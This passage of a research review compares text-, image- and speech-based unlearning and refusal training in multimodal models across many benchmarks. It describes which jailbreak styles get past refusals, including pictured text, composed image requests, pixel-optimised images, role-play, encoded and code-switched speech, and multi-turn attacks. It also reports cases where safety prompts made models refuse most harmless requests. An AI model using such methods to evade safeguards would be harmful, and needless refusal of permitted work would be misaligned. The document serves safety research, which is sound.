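If a model fails when given the name but succeeds when given the picture, it must still store the fact, unless the picture shows the answer. A portrait of a singer does not show where she was born. But UNLINK-VL also includes films, albums and organizations, and posters, covers and logos often have names printed on them. A printed title makes a depicted request close to a transcribed one, and a printed answer, such as the artist's name on an album cover, lets the model respond correctly without having stored the fact.

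On the same test pictures and questions, the model scored 71.0 percent after text-based NPO and 45.2 percent after image-based NPO. If it had been reading the answers off the pictures, both scores should have stayed high. So at least the 26-point difference probably depends on stored knowledge, unless image-based training also taught the model to ignore what it could read.

After image-based unlearning, a model may still know the facts but no longer recognize the subject in the image. Typed questions can help check this because they name the subject. In UNLINK-VL, image-based NPO lowered accuracy on typed questions too, so lost recognition cannot be the whole explanation. It may account for some of the larger drop on image questions, but the benchmark doesn't test whether the model can identify its subjects, so lost recognition is hard to separate from lost knowledge.

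In *PPU-Bench*, Guang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) found a much clearer case of lost recognition, in which the facts remained intact but could no longer be reached from a person's face. They used facts that Qwen3-VL-8B already knew about 500 public figures and tried to remove everything about 30 percent of these people. One method, gradient difference, combines gradient ascent on the forgotten people with ordinary training on the retained ones. It cut accuracy on multiple-choice questions with an image from 60.4 to 14.0 percent, while accuracy on the same questions with the name typed went from 60.0 to 62.3 percent. On Gemma3-12B, image accuracy fell from 62.7 to 10.7 percent and text accuracy again barely changed. Accuracy on image questions about the retained people hardly changed on either model.

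The same study also had the model forget only the sensitive facts about each person. The same face appears in both the forget set and the retain set, so a model that stopped recognizing it would do badly on the facts it was supposed to keep. Gradient difference lowered accuracy on the sensitive facts from 65.3 to 34.8 percent with images and from 60.2 to 31.2 percent with text, while scores on the other facts rose slightly. What the model loses seems to depend on what the training data penalizes it for losing. If nothing in the retain set requires recognizing a face, breaking that recognition is an easy way to satisfy the training objective.

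This may also explain why image-based unlearning carried over to text in UNLINK-VL but not in the complete-removal setting of PPU-Bench. The four methods in UNLINK-VL trained only on material about the forgotten subjects, with no retain term to protect the others. Plain NPO in PPU-Bench also lowered accuracy in both modalities, from 60.4 to 50.7 percent on images and from 60.0 to 53.9 percent on text, and it harmed performance on the retained people about as much as on the forgotten ones. But neither study isolates the effect of the retain term, and the two also differ in their subjects and question formats.

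Guang and colleagues also showed the unlearned models new photographs of the same people. This recovered answers most strongly in the complete-removal setting, which suggests that part of the unlearning was tied to the pictures used in training.

A year earlier, in *PULSE*, Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues (2025) taught LLaVA-1.5-13B facts about 100 invented people, then used gradient ascent to make it forget 50 of them, with equal numbers of image and text questions. Accuracy on the forgotten people fell from 78.0 to 9.6 percent for image questions, but only from 76.8 to 35.2 percent for text questions. They suspected that such unlearning may merely "break the alignment between image and knowledge." When they froze the projector and changed only the language model, accuracy was 24.8 percent for image questions and 33.2 percent for text questions. The gap shrank from about 26 points to 8,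 as one would expect if much of the original damage was in the connection between image and language.

Some knowledge may have survived in text, but this experiment doesn't show that much of it did. Accuracy fell almost as much for the people the model was meant to remember, from 70.0 to 14.8 percent on images and from 76.8 to 29.2 percent on text, so the model had become worse at answering questions about anyone in the dataset. The questions were also multiple-choice, and if they had four options each, a text score of 35 percent is not far above the 25 percent that guessing would give.

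PULSE also tried to remove LLaVA's existing knowledge of real celebrities. This cut the model's score on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, by over 90 percent, whereas removing knowledge of the invented people lowered it by about 10 percent at most. UNLINK-VL's subjects were also real, but its LoRA runs stayed within two points of the original MMBench score. PULSE used LoRA for the invented people and does not list it for the celebrities, so the difference may come partly from how many weights each experiment changed.

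### Earlier experiments with invented people

The first comparisons of text-based and image-based unlearning used invented profiles. The first two benchmarks date from 2024 and used models that are now old. These benchmarks are mainly useful for showing how the form of the test affects the result.

Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench*, taught LLaVA-1.5-7B the profiles of 500 invented people with generated portraits. They then used gradient ascent to make it forget 5 percent of the profiles, training on either text alone or images with text. On multiple-choice questions, each method worked better in the modality it had used. When the model had to write an answer or fill in a blank, text-only training suppressed more of the targeted information in both modalities.

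The test explains at least some of the apparent contradiction between that second result and UNLINK-VL. The fill-in-the-blank questions always gave the person's name, so the model didn't need to recognize anyone in the portrait, and a change tied to the written name can take effect as usual. Text-only training also did more harm to written answers about retained people and real celebrities, so part of its apparent strength was general damage. The effects were also small. In the main experiment, gradient ascent lowered multiple-choice accuracy on the forgotten people only from 51.7 to 44.4 percent.

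Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues (2024), in *CLEAR*, compared unlearning with text only, images only and both. They gave generated faces to 200 invented authors from an earlier text benchmark, trained a LLaVA model on 4,000 text questions and 3,770 captioned images, and then made it forget 20 of the authors. Their forget score runs from 0 to 1 and is based largely on image questions and image captions, so the text-only column below mostly measures how well unlearning with text transfers to images. The model scored 0.35 before unlearning. The target is 0.19, the score of a reference model trained without the 20 authors.

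| Method | Text only | Images only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Training on "I don't know" | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| LLMU (ascent, refusals and a drift penalty) | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| NPO | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.00 |

Three of the four methods left the score above its starting point when they used text alone, so there is no sign that their effect reached the images. The exception was NPO, which scored 0.29 and left the retained knowledge intact. The figures only partly support Dontsov and colleagues' conclusion that unlearning both modalities together works best. DPO came closer to the target with images alone, and NPO's zero with both modalities reflects a collapse, because its score on the retained authors also fell to zero. Small differences deserve little weight, since the paper elsewhere gives 0.22 instead of 0.28 for DPO on both modalities.

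CLEAR also shows that a picture can reveal part of the answer. Its captions describe the scene in the image, such as what the author is doing and where, so any model that processes the image can get some of the caption right. This is probably one reason the reference model, which was never trained on the 20 authors, did not score close to zero. Only the 0.16 difference between 0.19 and 0.35 reflected knowledge that unlearning could remove.

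*UMU-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests every item of knowledge with both a text-only question and a question with an image. Like MLLMU-Bench, it covers 500 invented people and 153 real ones. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, text-based unlearning worked best for text questions and image-based unlearning for image questions. According to Wang and colleagues, combining them improved results on both kinds of question, but the results depended on the balance between the two parts of the loss, and extreme ratios made training unstable.

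On the whole, these results favor training on both modalities as a remedy for poor transfer, but it doesn't guarantee equal forgetting. PULSE trained on equal numbers of text and image questions, and text accuracy afterward was still more than three times as high as image accuracy.

### The modality in which the model learned the fact

In real models, nobody can say with certainty whether a fact came from text, captioned images or both. Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, removed this uncertainty by inventing 100 people and controlling how Gemma-3-4B learned their names. They trained one version of the model only on photographs of the people and another only on written descriptions of their appearance. Each version then had to name the people from a new photograph and from a new description.

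Learning carried over better from photographs to descriptions than the other way, as unlearning does in UNLINK-VL. The model trained on descriptions named every person correctly from a new description, but only about 35 percent from a photograph. The model trained on photographs named everyone from a new photograph and between 62 and 68 percent from a description. Models of 12 and 27 billion parameters were more accurate overall, but the rate of transfer stayed nearly the same. Adding pairs of similar images and captions to the training data raised the rate, but adding ordinary captioned photographs from a public collection did not.

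Wen and colleagues then tried to remove the names. Gradient ascent damaged the model too much, so they trained it to give each person a different name and measured how often the original one disappeared. When they used the modality the model had learned the names in, accuracy fell by similar proportions in both modalities. When they used the other modality, the effect was mostly limited to that other modality. For example, a model that had learned the names from photographs and was then trained on new names using descriptions could still give the old names when shown the photographs.

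The fact to be removed in this experiment is a person's name, so losing the fact is the same as losing the ability to recognize the person. The photographs do not reveal the name, though they give a faint clue because the researchers chose names to suit each person's gender and background. It is less clear whether the model lost the old names, because teaching it a new answer may only suppress the old one.

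The result also seems at first to conflict with UNLINK-VL, where text-based unlearning worked poorly on images. Language backbones learn most of their facts from text, so one would expect it to work about equally well in both modalities. The difference may lie in the number of steps. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the model goes straight from a photograph to a name. In UNLINK-VL, the model has to identify the subject and then retrieve a separate fact about it, and training on written passages may change only the retrieval that starts from a written name. Where in the model this recall happens may also matter, which is a question for the section on names, pictures and internal representations.

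Wen and colleagues tested such two-step retrieval by teaching models to name people from photographs and, separately, to give the favorite number that belongs to each name. The models mastered both tasks, but when they were shown a photograph and asked for the number, they answered correctly 65 percent of the time. With written descriptions in place of photographs, the figure was 11 percent. A fact stored under a name is therefore often, but not always, reachable from a face, even if no training example connected the two.

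### Counting every route together

Average accuracy in each modality understates what a persistent user can find out, because only one query has to succeed. Sun and colleagues measured this on their 60 invented people, whom a user could identify by name, face or fingerprint. They applied the version of MMUnlearner that changes only the language weights, then tested the attributes that the model had known before unlearning. Qwen3-VL-2B still correctly gave 24.6 percent of these attributes when prompted with the name, 55.1 percent with the face, 40.6 percent with the fingerprint, and 71.0 percent with at least one of the three. The 8-billion-parameter model gave less than 16 percent with each identifier alone, but 24.6 percent with at least one of them.

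Whether more of the removed answers stay available through text or through images also depends on the model and on which weights are edited. The same language-side edit on Qwen3-VL-2B left 25 percent of the answers available through text and 48 percent through images. An edit to the vision encoder of LLaVA-1.5-13B left 74 percent available through text and 54 percent through images. In both cases more answers survived in the modality that was not edited, but Sun and colleagues found no choice of weights that worked best across all their models.

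Some of this recovery comes from inference or guessing rather than memory. Across 15 combinations of model and MMUnlearner version, at least one route always recovered a forgotten person's gender, but a model can infer gender from a face or first name. The models gave the correct medication in 98.7 percent of cases, but 41 of the 60 people took none, so "None" was a good guess. Identity numbers are a better test of memory because each belongs to one person and can't be inferred from a face or name. The models still produced the correct number in 30.7 percent of cases.

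## Refusals trained on text and tested with images

Early work on harmful requests gave more hopeful results than the work on facts. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Can Textual Unlearning Solve Cross-Modality Safety Alignment?*, used only written examples to make vision-language models unlearn harmful answers. They reported that the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing, fell below 8 percent both for typed requests and for requests with images. They used seven datasets and concluded that adding images to the unlearning brought no benefit and required far more computation. If that held generally, developers could protect a model against harmful requests with images without collecting any harmful images.

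### A three-part loss applied to text

The training changes only the language backbone, through LoRA, and leaves the encoder and projector as they were. It minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}=-0.5\,\ell(x_h,y_h)+\ell(x_h,y_r)+D_{\text{KL}}\left(p_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,p_\theta\right)$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary training loss, $x_h$ a harmful request, $y_h$ a harmful answer to it and $y_r$ a refusal. These are the three terms that Balaji and colleagues later adopted: gradient ascent, refusal training and a penalty for drift on harmless questions.

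The argument for using text alone is that the language backbone generates every answer, so if it has learned not to continue a harmful context, it should stop whether that context arrived as words or as an image. Chakraborty and colleagues also expected the ascent term to generalize better than refusal training alone. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model toward one fixed reply, so it may memorize the training pairs. If such a model still produces the first few words of a harmful answer, it tends to continue. Their support for this hypothesis is a few examples in which an unlearned model abandons a harmful answer partway through.

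An earlier version of the paper, *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* (2024), gives detailed results for two LLaVA models. It used six datasets, two of them harmless, and its image results come from two sets of attacks. The first is a sample of JailbreakV, a broad collection of image-and-text jailbreaks (requests designed to get around a model's refusals). Llama Guard, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe, flagged 37.5 percent of LLaVA-1.5's answers to this sample as unsafe before unlearning and 1.8 percent afterward. The second, Jailbreak in Pieces, pairs specially altered images with harmless wording. The rate on this set fell from 75.7 to 7.5 percent.

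The same unlearning method did worse with images in the training data, leaving rates of 21.0 and 28.5 percent. But those images all came from FigStep, a small set of harmful requests shown as pictures of text, while the written examples covered many more kinds of harm. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on refusals to JailbreakV's image-and-text requests, the rates were 6.8 and 7.9 percent, close to the text-only result. They acknowledge that the image data lacked coverage. The experiment shows that broad written examples work better than narrow pictured ones, but it doesn't show that images add nothing. The evidence that text-only training saves computation is clearer, since it took 2.2 hours compared with about 14.

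### Tests that a model can pass without the image

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argued in *VLSBench* that text-only training succeeded because, in most tests, the written question already revealed the danger in the picture. For example, a question about forging identity papers came with a picture of forged papers. A model could refuse such a request from the words alone.

A safety classifier scored four common tests twice, once with the image and question together and once with the question alone. In JailbreakV, it flagged 65.4 percent of the pairs as harmful, and 65.0 percent when given only the question. The difference was below one percentage point in all four tests.

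On tests like these, refusals trained on text did about as well as refusals trained on images and text. After fine-tuning on written refusals, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave safe responses to 95.8 percent of JailbreakV requests. The best image-and-text method, DPO, reached 97.1 percent.

Hu and colleagues then built a test without the leak. They had a language model rewrite harmful questions until the words alone were harmless, paired them with generated or collected images that supplied the harmful content, and checked the pairs by hand. The 2,241 pairs are composed requests. A response counted as safe if the model refused or gave a warning. The table shows the percentage of safe responses before and after ordinary fine-tuning on refusals.

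| Model | Original | Trained on text | Trained on images and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.6 | 14.0 | 21.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 8.7 | 14.7 | 28.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 13.8 | 67.4 | 78.4 |

Refusals trained on text mostly failed on the two LLaVA models, but training on both images and text didn't do well either. The strongest method tried on the 7B model, reinforcement learning on image-and-text preferences, reached only 35.5 percent.

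Training on written refusals alone raised Qwen2-VL's score by 54 points, compared with 65 for training with images. As Hu and colleagues stress, text training helps less than image training on all three models, but the difference between the models is much larger than the difference between the training sets. Qwen2-VL may be better at connecting images with what it learned from text. It may also have become more cautious in general. This test can't detect that because every pair in it is harmful, so a model that warned about everything would score 100 percent.

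The questions may not be entirely neutral either. On a sample of 200 pairs, the original Qwen2-VL responded safely to 16.0 percent of the questions with the image and 29.5 percent without it. Some of the extra refusals may have occurred only because the question made no sense without the image.

Hu and colleagues also repeated the text unlearning of Chakraborty and colleagues on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The method made over 95 percent of responses safe on the older tests, but the model began repeating itself, and its scores on two tests of general ability, MME and MMVet, fell to zero. Chakraborty and colleagues had found no loss of accuracy on VQA-v2, a test of short questions about images. Repetitive text contains no harmful answers, so some of the drop in attack success may come from damage to the model rather than refusal. Hu and colleagues did not include this method in their comparison on the new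 test, but a related form of text-only unlearning made just 11.7 percent of responses safe there.

### Transfer in both directions

Chakraborty and colleagues tested whether unlearning with text carries over to images, but not the reverse. Balaji and colleagues measured both directions in July 2026 on LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS, which connect images to text in different ways.

For the first direction, they trained on 1,500 written examples and tested with 500 FigStep images. For the second, they trained on 1,500 image-and-text jailbreaks from JailbreakV and tested with 72 typed questions on 12 harmful subjects from the training data. In both cases they changed only the language backbone. They judged the responses automatically, with Llama Guard and with a program that looks for typical refusal phrases. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded before and after unlearning.

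| Model | Text to images: Llama Guard | Text to images: string matching | Images to text: Llama Guard | Images to text: string matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 33.8 → 0.4 | 85.6 → 0.9 | 36.1 → 13.9 | 73.6 → 40.3 |
| IDEFICS | 0.3 → 0.0 | 92.6 → 0.0 | 31.9 → 9.7 | 100.0 → 31.9 |
| InstructBLIP | 12.4 → 0.0 | 96.6 → 4.4 | 15.3 → 2.8 | 95.2 → 3.1 |

Refusals trained on text transferred almost completely to images. Llama Guard flagged less than 0.5 percent of each model's answers, and string matching found few answers that were not refusals. For IDEFICS, the Llama Guard figure is little evidence of transfer, because the model gave almost no harmful answers to these images before the training.

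In the transfer from images to text, the classifier still flagged 13.9 percent of answers from LLaVA, 9.7 percent from IDEFICS and 2.8 percent from InstructBLIP. Balaji and colleagues attribute the differences to how tightly each design couples images with text. That is plausible, but with 72 questions, these percentages amount to ten, seven and two harmful answers. In another experiment with the same settings, IDEFICS gave only one harmful answer and LLaVA gave twelve. The result for IDEFICS, at least, varies too much between experiments to reveal much about its architecture.

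Calling the second direction "images to text" is also a problem because JailbreakV requests include words, and Hu and colleagues found that these words usually revealed the harm. The models therefore saw harmful text during training that was meant to be visual. *Words Before Pixels* (2026) uses a cleaner design for unlearning, with image-only, text-only and combined versions of each example.

### More varied pictures of text

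FigStep images all follow one style, so Balaji and colleagues made a second set of requests presented as images, in eleven styles including role-play, other languages and encoded text. They showed these to the models that had unlearned from text. Llama Guard flagged as unsafe 16.3 percent of the answers from LLaVA, 19.2 percent from InstructBLIP and 39.4 percent from IDEFICS. String matching classified 58 to 69 percent of the answers as non-refusals. The paper reports 90 images in the set, but these percentages fit a total of 104 better.

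Balaji and colleagues conclude that attackers can recover most of the behavior that unlearning had suppressed. Their results don't establish this, because they don't report how often the models gave harmful answers to the varied pictures before unlearning. LLaVA's rate of 16.3 percent after unlearning would be a large improvement if the original rate was 70 percent, but no improvement if it was 16 percent. For IDEFICS, Llama Guard flagged 0.3 percent of the answers to FigStep before unlearning, so the model's 39.4 percent on the new pictures can hardly be the return of behavior that was suppressed in the FigStep test. The new requests seem to be more effective against this model regardless of unlearning.

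They also don't report how the unlearned models respond to the same requests typed as text. Role-play and unusual wording can get around refusals in plain text too, so the pictures may not cause the higher rates.

### What the automatic judges get wrong

For LLaVA, one judge counted 16 percent of the answers to the varied pictures as successful attacks and the other counted 69 percent. String matching searches for 28 phrases, such as "I cannot" and "as an AI," and counts any answer without one as a successful attack. Unlearned models often produce text that isn't a refusal but is useless to an attacker. In examples from one of the unlearned LLaVA models, the answer repeatedly restates the question or claims not to understand it. String matching counts these as successful attacks, while Llama Guard correctly labels them safe. String matching also makes the opposite error, because its list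 includes words such as "dangerous" and it counts a harmful answer containing one of them as a refusal.

Llama Guard assesses the content of the whole answer but misses a good deal of harm. Balaji and colleagues had three people label answers without knowing which model or stage of training they came from. On 175 shared answers, their agreement on safe versus unsafe was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Llama Guard caught 51 percent of the answers these raters found unsafe, while string matching caught 72 percent. However, 90 percent of the answers Llama Guard flagged were unsafe, compared with 69 percent for string matching. On answers from unlearned models, Llama Guard missed 74 percent of the unsafe ones.

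The true rates for the varied pictures therefore probably lie between the two counts. The raters' labels cover several tests together, so they don't give a corrected figure for this one. Human-judged attack success fell by 36 percentage points overall, which confirms that unlearning had a real effect. The raters also found answers that refused the request but still revealed part of the harmful information. Neither automatic judge is designed to detect such answers.

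These errors also vary in direction, so readers cannot apply a standard correction. In tests of audio models, *SARSteer* (2025) compared a language model's verdicts with human labels on 500 answers and found 43 false alarms and only 3 misses. All the false alarms were refusals followed by an explanation of the danger or a legitimate suggestion. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) cites audits in which the style of an answer changed how much harm a judge missed.

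A residual rate of 1 or 2 percent after unlearning is hard to tell from zero, because measured success rates depend on how responses are judged. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) ran eight evaluation methods on 1,040 responses to one text attack. The methods disagreed on 112 responses, which included 39 of the 48 that humans had labeled as successes. Depending on the method, the attack's success rate ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 percent. Raising the threshold on a single judge's scores from 3 to the maximum of 5 lowered the rate from 4.6 to 1.3 percent. The drop in LLaVA's non-refusals from 85.6 to 0.9 percent, however, is far too large to be a judging error.

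### Four kinds of image jailbreak

Text training seems to give more or less protection depending on whether the harmful request is transcribed, depicted or composed. In a fourth kind of jailbreak, an attacker uses numerical optimization to change an image's pixels until the model responds as the attacker wants. The changes can be too small for a person to notice.

Putting harmful instructions in a picture of text has become a less effective way around refusals than its reputation suggests. *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models with 16,320 requests each, combining 272 harmful aims, six framings, five kinds of accompanying picture, and either typed or pictured instructions. The typed instructions succeeded 50.7 percent of the time and the pictured ones 40.6 percent. Excluding cases where models misread the pictured text narrowed the gap only slightly, to 50.9 versus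 42.3 percent. *StructBreak* (2026) also notes that attacks with pictured text work much less well on frontier models than on earlier ones.

The averages cover models with very different success rates, from 2.2 percent for GPT-5 and 9.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 78.4 percent for GLM-4.6V. GPT-5 was also the judge, so its own low score deserves some caution. The success rates for typed and pictured instructions differed by 50.5 points on LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 and by less than a point on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

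Models refuse harmful pictures less often than images of harmful text. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed ten models both kinds of image with the same neutral question about the activity shown. The models refused 62 to 100 percent of the images of text and 10 to 93 percent of the pictures, and every model refused the text more often. InternVL3.5-8B, for instance, refused 89.2 percent of the images of text and 57.8 percent of the pictures.

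Li and colleagues infer that refusal depends mainly on harmful words, which the model can read from an image and process as it would typed text. Consistent with this, the models refused 11 to 60 percent of unrelated harmless questions when a picture of harmful text was attached, compared with at most about 6 percent without an image. But a photograph is often more ambiguous than a sentence, so an answer to a harmful picture is not necessarily a failure.

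Composed requests were the hardest in the older results. On VLSBench in 2025, 50 percent of Gemini 1.5 Pro's responses were unsafe, compared with 74 percent for Llama 3.2 Vision and 79 percent for GPT-4o. All three models are now dated. More recently, *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that models refused harmful requests less often when asked to locate something in an image than when asked a question about it. Adding a safety instruction helped unevenly, and in one setting it led Qwen3-VL to refuse 43.7 percent of harmless questions.

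An image can also make a model more likely to comply with a request whose text is already harmful. In MMJailBench, attacks succeeded 34.8 percent of the time without an image, 37.0 percent with a blank one and 47.7 percent with an authorization document, which made the request look legitimate. The wording had a larger effect, as success rates differed by more than 40 points between the most and least successful framings. Older estimates of the effect of images may therefore be too high. According to *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), a well-known attack from 2024 raised the rate of harmful responses by 20 to 40 points, but it changed the text along with the image.

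Merely attaching an image can raise or lower how often a model refuses. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) points out that multimodal safety studies usually vary the request or the image content without isolating this effect. In tests by Li and colleagues, a blank image raised Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate on harmful typed requests from 85.6 to 95.6 percent and lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 90.7 to 85.2 percent.

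The best figures for numerically altered images are still from Chakraborty and colleagues in 2024. Before unlearning, attacks using such images succeeded on 75.7 percent of attempts against LLaVA-1.5 and 54.9 percent against LLaVA-1.6. Text unlearning cut these rates to 7.5 and 2.1 percent, which is some of the best evidence that its effect extends beyond readable words. *StructBreak* notes that these attacks often fail on other models or after ordinary image compression, so they are less practical than the rates suggest.

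### Why refusals and facts seem to transfer in opposite directions

Balaji and colleagues found that refusals transferred better from text to images than from images to text. Liu and colleagues found the reverse for facts with UNLINK-VL. The two studies can be compared by the share of the effect that carries over, calculated as for UNLINK-VL. From images to text, the share for refusals was 65 percent on LLaVA, 86 percent on InstructBLIP and 96 percent on IDEFICS, as measured with Llama Guard, compared with about 60 percent for facts. The results differ mainly in transfer from text to images, where nearly all of the effect carried over for refusals but only a fifth to a third for facts.

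One possible reason is that a refusal is a single response that suits many requests, so a broad change in the backbone can produce it without affecting what the model knows about any particular subject. To remove a fact, training has to block every route to one specific answer. But if this were the whole explanation, text-trained refusals should also have worked on VLSBench, and on the LLaVA models they mostly didn't. A very broad change should also make the model refuse harmless images. Balaji and colleagues didn't test their text-trained models for that, but Chakraborty and colleagues found that VQA-v2 accuracy was unchanged, which is evidence against such refusals.

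The kind of request explains more. FigStep images contain the same sort of words that the models had learned to refuse, while UNLINK-VL replaces the name with a picture of the subject. When Li and colleagues kept the question the same and changed only the image, all ten models refused images of words more often than images of scenes. A direct test would show a photograph of the written question to a model that had unlearned the singer's birthplace, but UNLINK-VL doesn't include one. Judging by the results for full-parameter NPO, about three quarters of the effect of unlearning would carry over if the photographed question behaved like a reworded one. Qwen2-VL is the main exception to the explanation based on the kind of request, because its text-trained refusals worked on most composed requests.

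The training loss is a less likely explanation. Balaji and colleagues trained their models toward a refusal as well as away from the harmful answer, which could matter if a general habit of refusing spreads more easily than a lost fact. But UNLINK-VL also includes models trained only to refuse, and on Qwen3-VL-8B their results carried over about as well as those of the other methods. On the 32-billion-parameter model, 30 percent of the effect carried over from text to images and 60 percent from images to text. A refusal term alone evidently doesn't reverse which direction is stronger, although nobody ran the full three-part loss on these facts.

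The two studies also share no models. Balaji and colleagues used designs from 2023, while UNLINK-VL used Qwen3-VL and Llama 3.2 Vision. The age of the models probably isn't the main cause of the different results, because CLEAR, the earlier benchmark of invented authors, also used a LLaVA model, and three of the four text-only methods it tested showed no sign of removing facts from answers to image questions.

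The difficulty of the tests may matter more than any of these. Balaji and colleagues tested transfer to images with pictures in one style, FigStep, but tested transfer to text with questions that ranged from direct requests to fiction and unfinished sentences. Their varied pictures are a fairer match for those questions. On these pictures, Llama Guard flagged 16.3, 19.2 and 39.4 percent of answers from the text-trained LLaVA, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS. On typed questions, it flagged 13.9, 2.8 and 9.7 percent of answers from the image-trained versions. String matching also gives the text-trained version the higher rate for all three models. Without a rate from before unlearning, this comparison cannot prove that refusals transfer worse from text to images than from images to text. But the claim that they transfer better depends heavily on the FigStep images, and refusals and facts may not differ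 in which direction transfers better.

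## Speech, other sounds and mixed inputs

A harmful request read aloud has the same words as the typed version, so refusals learned from text have a good chance of carrying over to speech. But a recording also contains information that a transcript leaves out, such as clues to the speaker's age. If an adult asks "How do I use a power drill to make holes in the wall?", the question is harmless and the model can answer it, but it should tell a young child to find a grown-up.

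*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests these two cases separately. In some of its 22 tasks, the risk is in the words, and every item comes as text, clear speech, and speech with varied speakers and background noise. In the others, the words are harmless and the risk is in the voice or the surroundings. The researchers ran 26,372 items in English and Chinese on eight versions of models that accept sound. Most of the speech is synthetic, but when three people recorded some of the same scripts, the average scores changed by only about 3 points.

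### Harmful requests read aloud

The models refused plain harmful requests about as often in speech as in text. The table gives the percentage of English requests refused, with jailbreaks limited to single-message ones. GPT-4o-Audio did not accept the text-only versions.

| Model | Harmful requests, typed | Harmful requests, spoken | Jailbreaks, typed | Jailbreaks, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 99.4 | 98.5 | 78.0 | 63.3 |
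| Mimo-Audio | 93.3 | 94.3 | 22.5 | 45.6 |
| Mimo-Audio, reasoning | 94.4 | 95.3 | 13.5 | 23.6 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0 | 98.2 | 43.6 | 44.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni, reasoning | 98.6 | 98.4 | 29.2 | 30.9 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | – | 97.0 | – | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3 | 92.2 | 17.4 | 47.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5 | 92.1 | 24.3 | 29.4 |

Jailbreaks worked better typed than spoken on every model except Kimi-Audio. Wang and colleagues suggest that models tend to give longer, more detailed harmful answers to typed prompts and short refusals to spoken ones. Some jailbreaks also disguise their wording, and reading them aloud may remove the disguise. Attacks spread over several turns worked even better, and most models then refused fewer than a quarter of the English requests, whether typed or spoken.

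These results fit the idea that refusals trained on text carry over to speech, but they don't prove it. The developers may also have trained on spoken requests, and they don't publish what their safety training contains.

Results for two earlier open models, Phi-4-multimodal and Qwen2-Audio, were less consistent. In *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave both models 1,400 harmful prompts, both typed and read by one synthetic voice. By their measure, safety worsened from text to speech by about 22 percent for Phi-4 and 31 percent for Qwen2-Audio. However, Phi-4's answers were more toxic when the prompt was spoken, while Qwen2-Audio's were more toxic when it was typed. The safety figures are rather uncertain because the automatic judge and a human annotator agreed on only 68 percent of the safety labels they compared.

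Aloufi and colleagues also had the same harmful prompts read in different accents. The harmfulness of the answers varied with the accent. For Phi-4, the largest differences were between African accents and English or American ones, and for Qwen2-Audio, between Indian accents and American or Australian ones.

In *SpeechJBB*, Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026) translated 100 harmful English requests into French, German, Italian and Spanish, made versions that switch between two of the five languages within a sentence, and played synthetic recordings to nine models. On average, the models complied with 16.4 percent of the requests in a single language, 17.0 percent of those that mixed English with another language, and 20.9 percent of those that mixed two languages other than English. Compliance varied much more between models, from 4.8 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 48.3 percent for Voxtral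 across all conditions.

Poor comprehension doesn't explain the increase in harmful compliance. The models carried out 70.9 percent of matched harmless requests in a single language, but 55.7 percent in mixtures without English. If worse comprehension were the only effect, compliance with harmful requests should have fallen too.

It is less clear that the mixing itself caused the increase in harmful compliance. The single-language average includes English, which usually had the lowest rate, so some of the increase may come from leaving English out. The study also has no typed versions of the requests, so it can't show whether speech weakened the refusals.

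Ceccatelli and colleagues then tried a system prompt that told the models to work out the most likely request in English and check it before answering. Voxtral's harmful compliance fell from 48.3 to 21.8 percent, but its refusals of harmless requests rose from 7 to 69 percent. With GPT-4o's audio model, harmful compliance fell by only 1.4 points, while refusals of harmless requests rose from about 11 to 89 percent.

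### Passwords and card numbers in speech

According to Wang and colleagues, models protect secrets such as account numbers and passwords less well in speech than in text, but their figures support this only for the two Gemini models. Gemini 3 Pro repeated 23.9 percent of the secrets when the request was typed and 77.7 percent when it was spoken clearly, and Gemini 3 Flash went from 68.5 to 89.8 percent. All five versions of the open models repeated slightly fewer secrets when the request was spoken, by 3 to 7 percentage points.

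Gemini 3 Flash correctly identified 98 percent of the English items in clear speech as sensitive but still gave out the secret in 88.8 percent of them.

This tests whether the model withholds a secret that the user includes in the request while asking the model to repeat, format, check or save it. A user who dictates a card number and asks for it to be formatted might reasonably expect to get it back. Because the secret is in the request, the results provide little evidence about whether speech can bring out private facts that a model learned in training.

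### Risks that only the sound reveals

The models did much worse when the words were harmless and the risk was evident only from the sound. A system prompt included a reminder that the right answer might depend on the speaker, the delivery or the background, but didn't specify what to listen for. A response counted as safe only if it mentioned the audible cue and then gave a warning or declined.

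In a separate test, the researchers played the same recordings and asked about the cue directly, for example whether the voice was a child's or an adult's. In the table, "recognized" is the percentage of correct answers to that question and "acted on" is the percentage of safe responses to the original request.

| Model | Child speaking: recognized | Acted on | Slurred speech: recognized | Acted on | Child in background: recognized | Acted on |
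|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 90.0 | 0.5 | 61.2 | 12.6 | 91.5 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni, reasoning | 92.0 | 18.5 | 81.6 | 25.9 | 96.0 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 57.5 | 0.0 | 92.8 | 2.7 | 39.1 | 0.0 |
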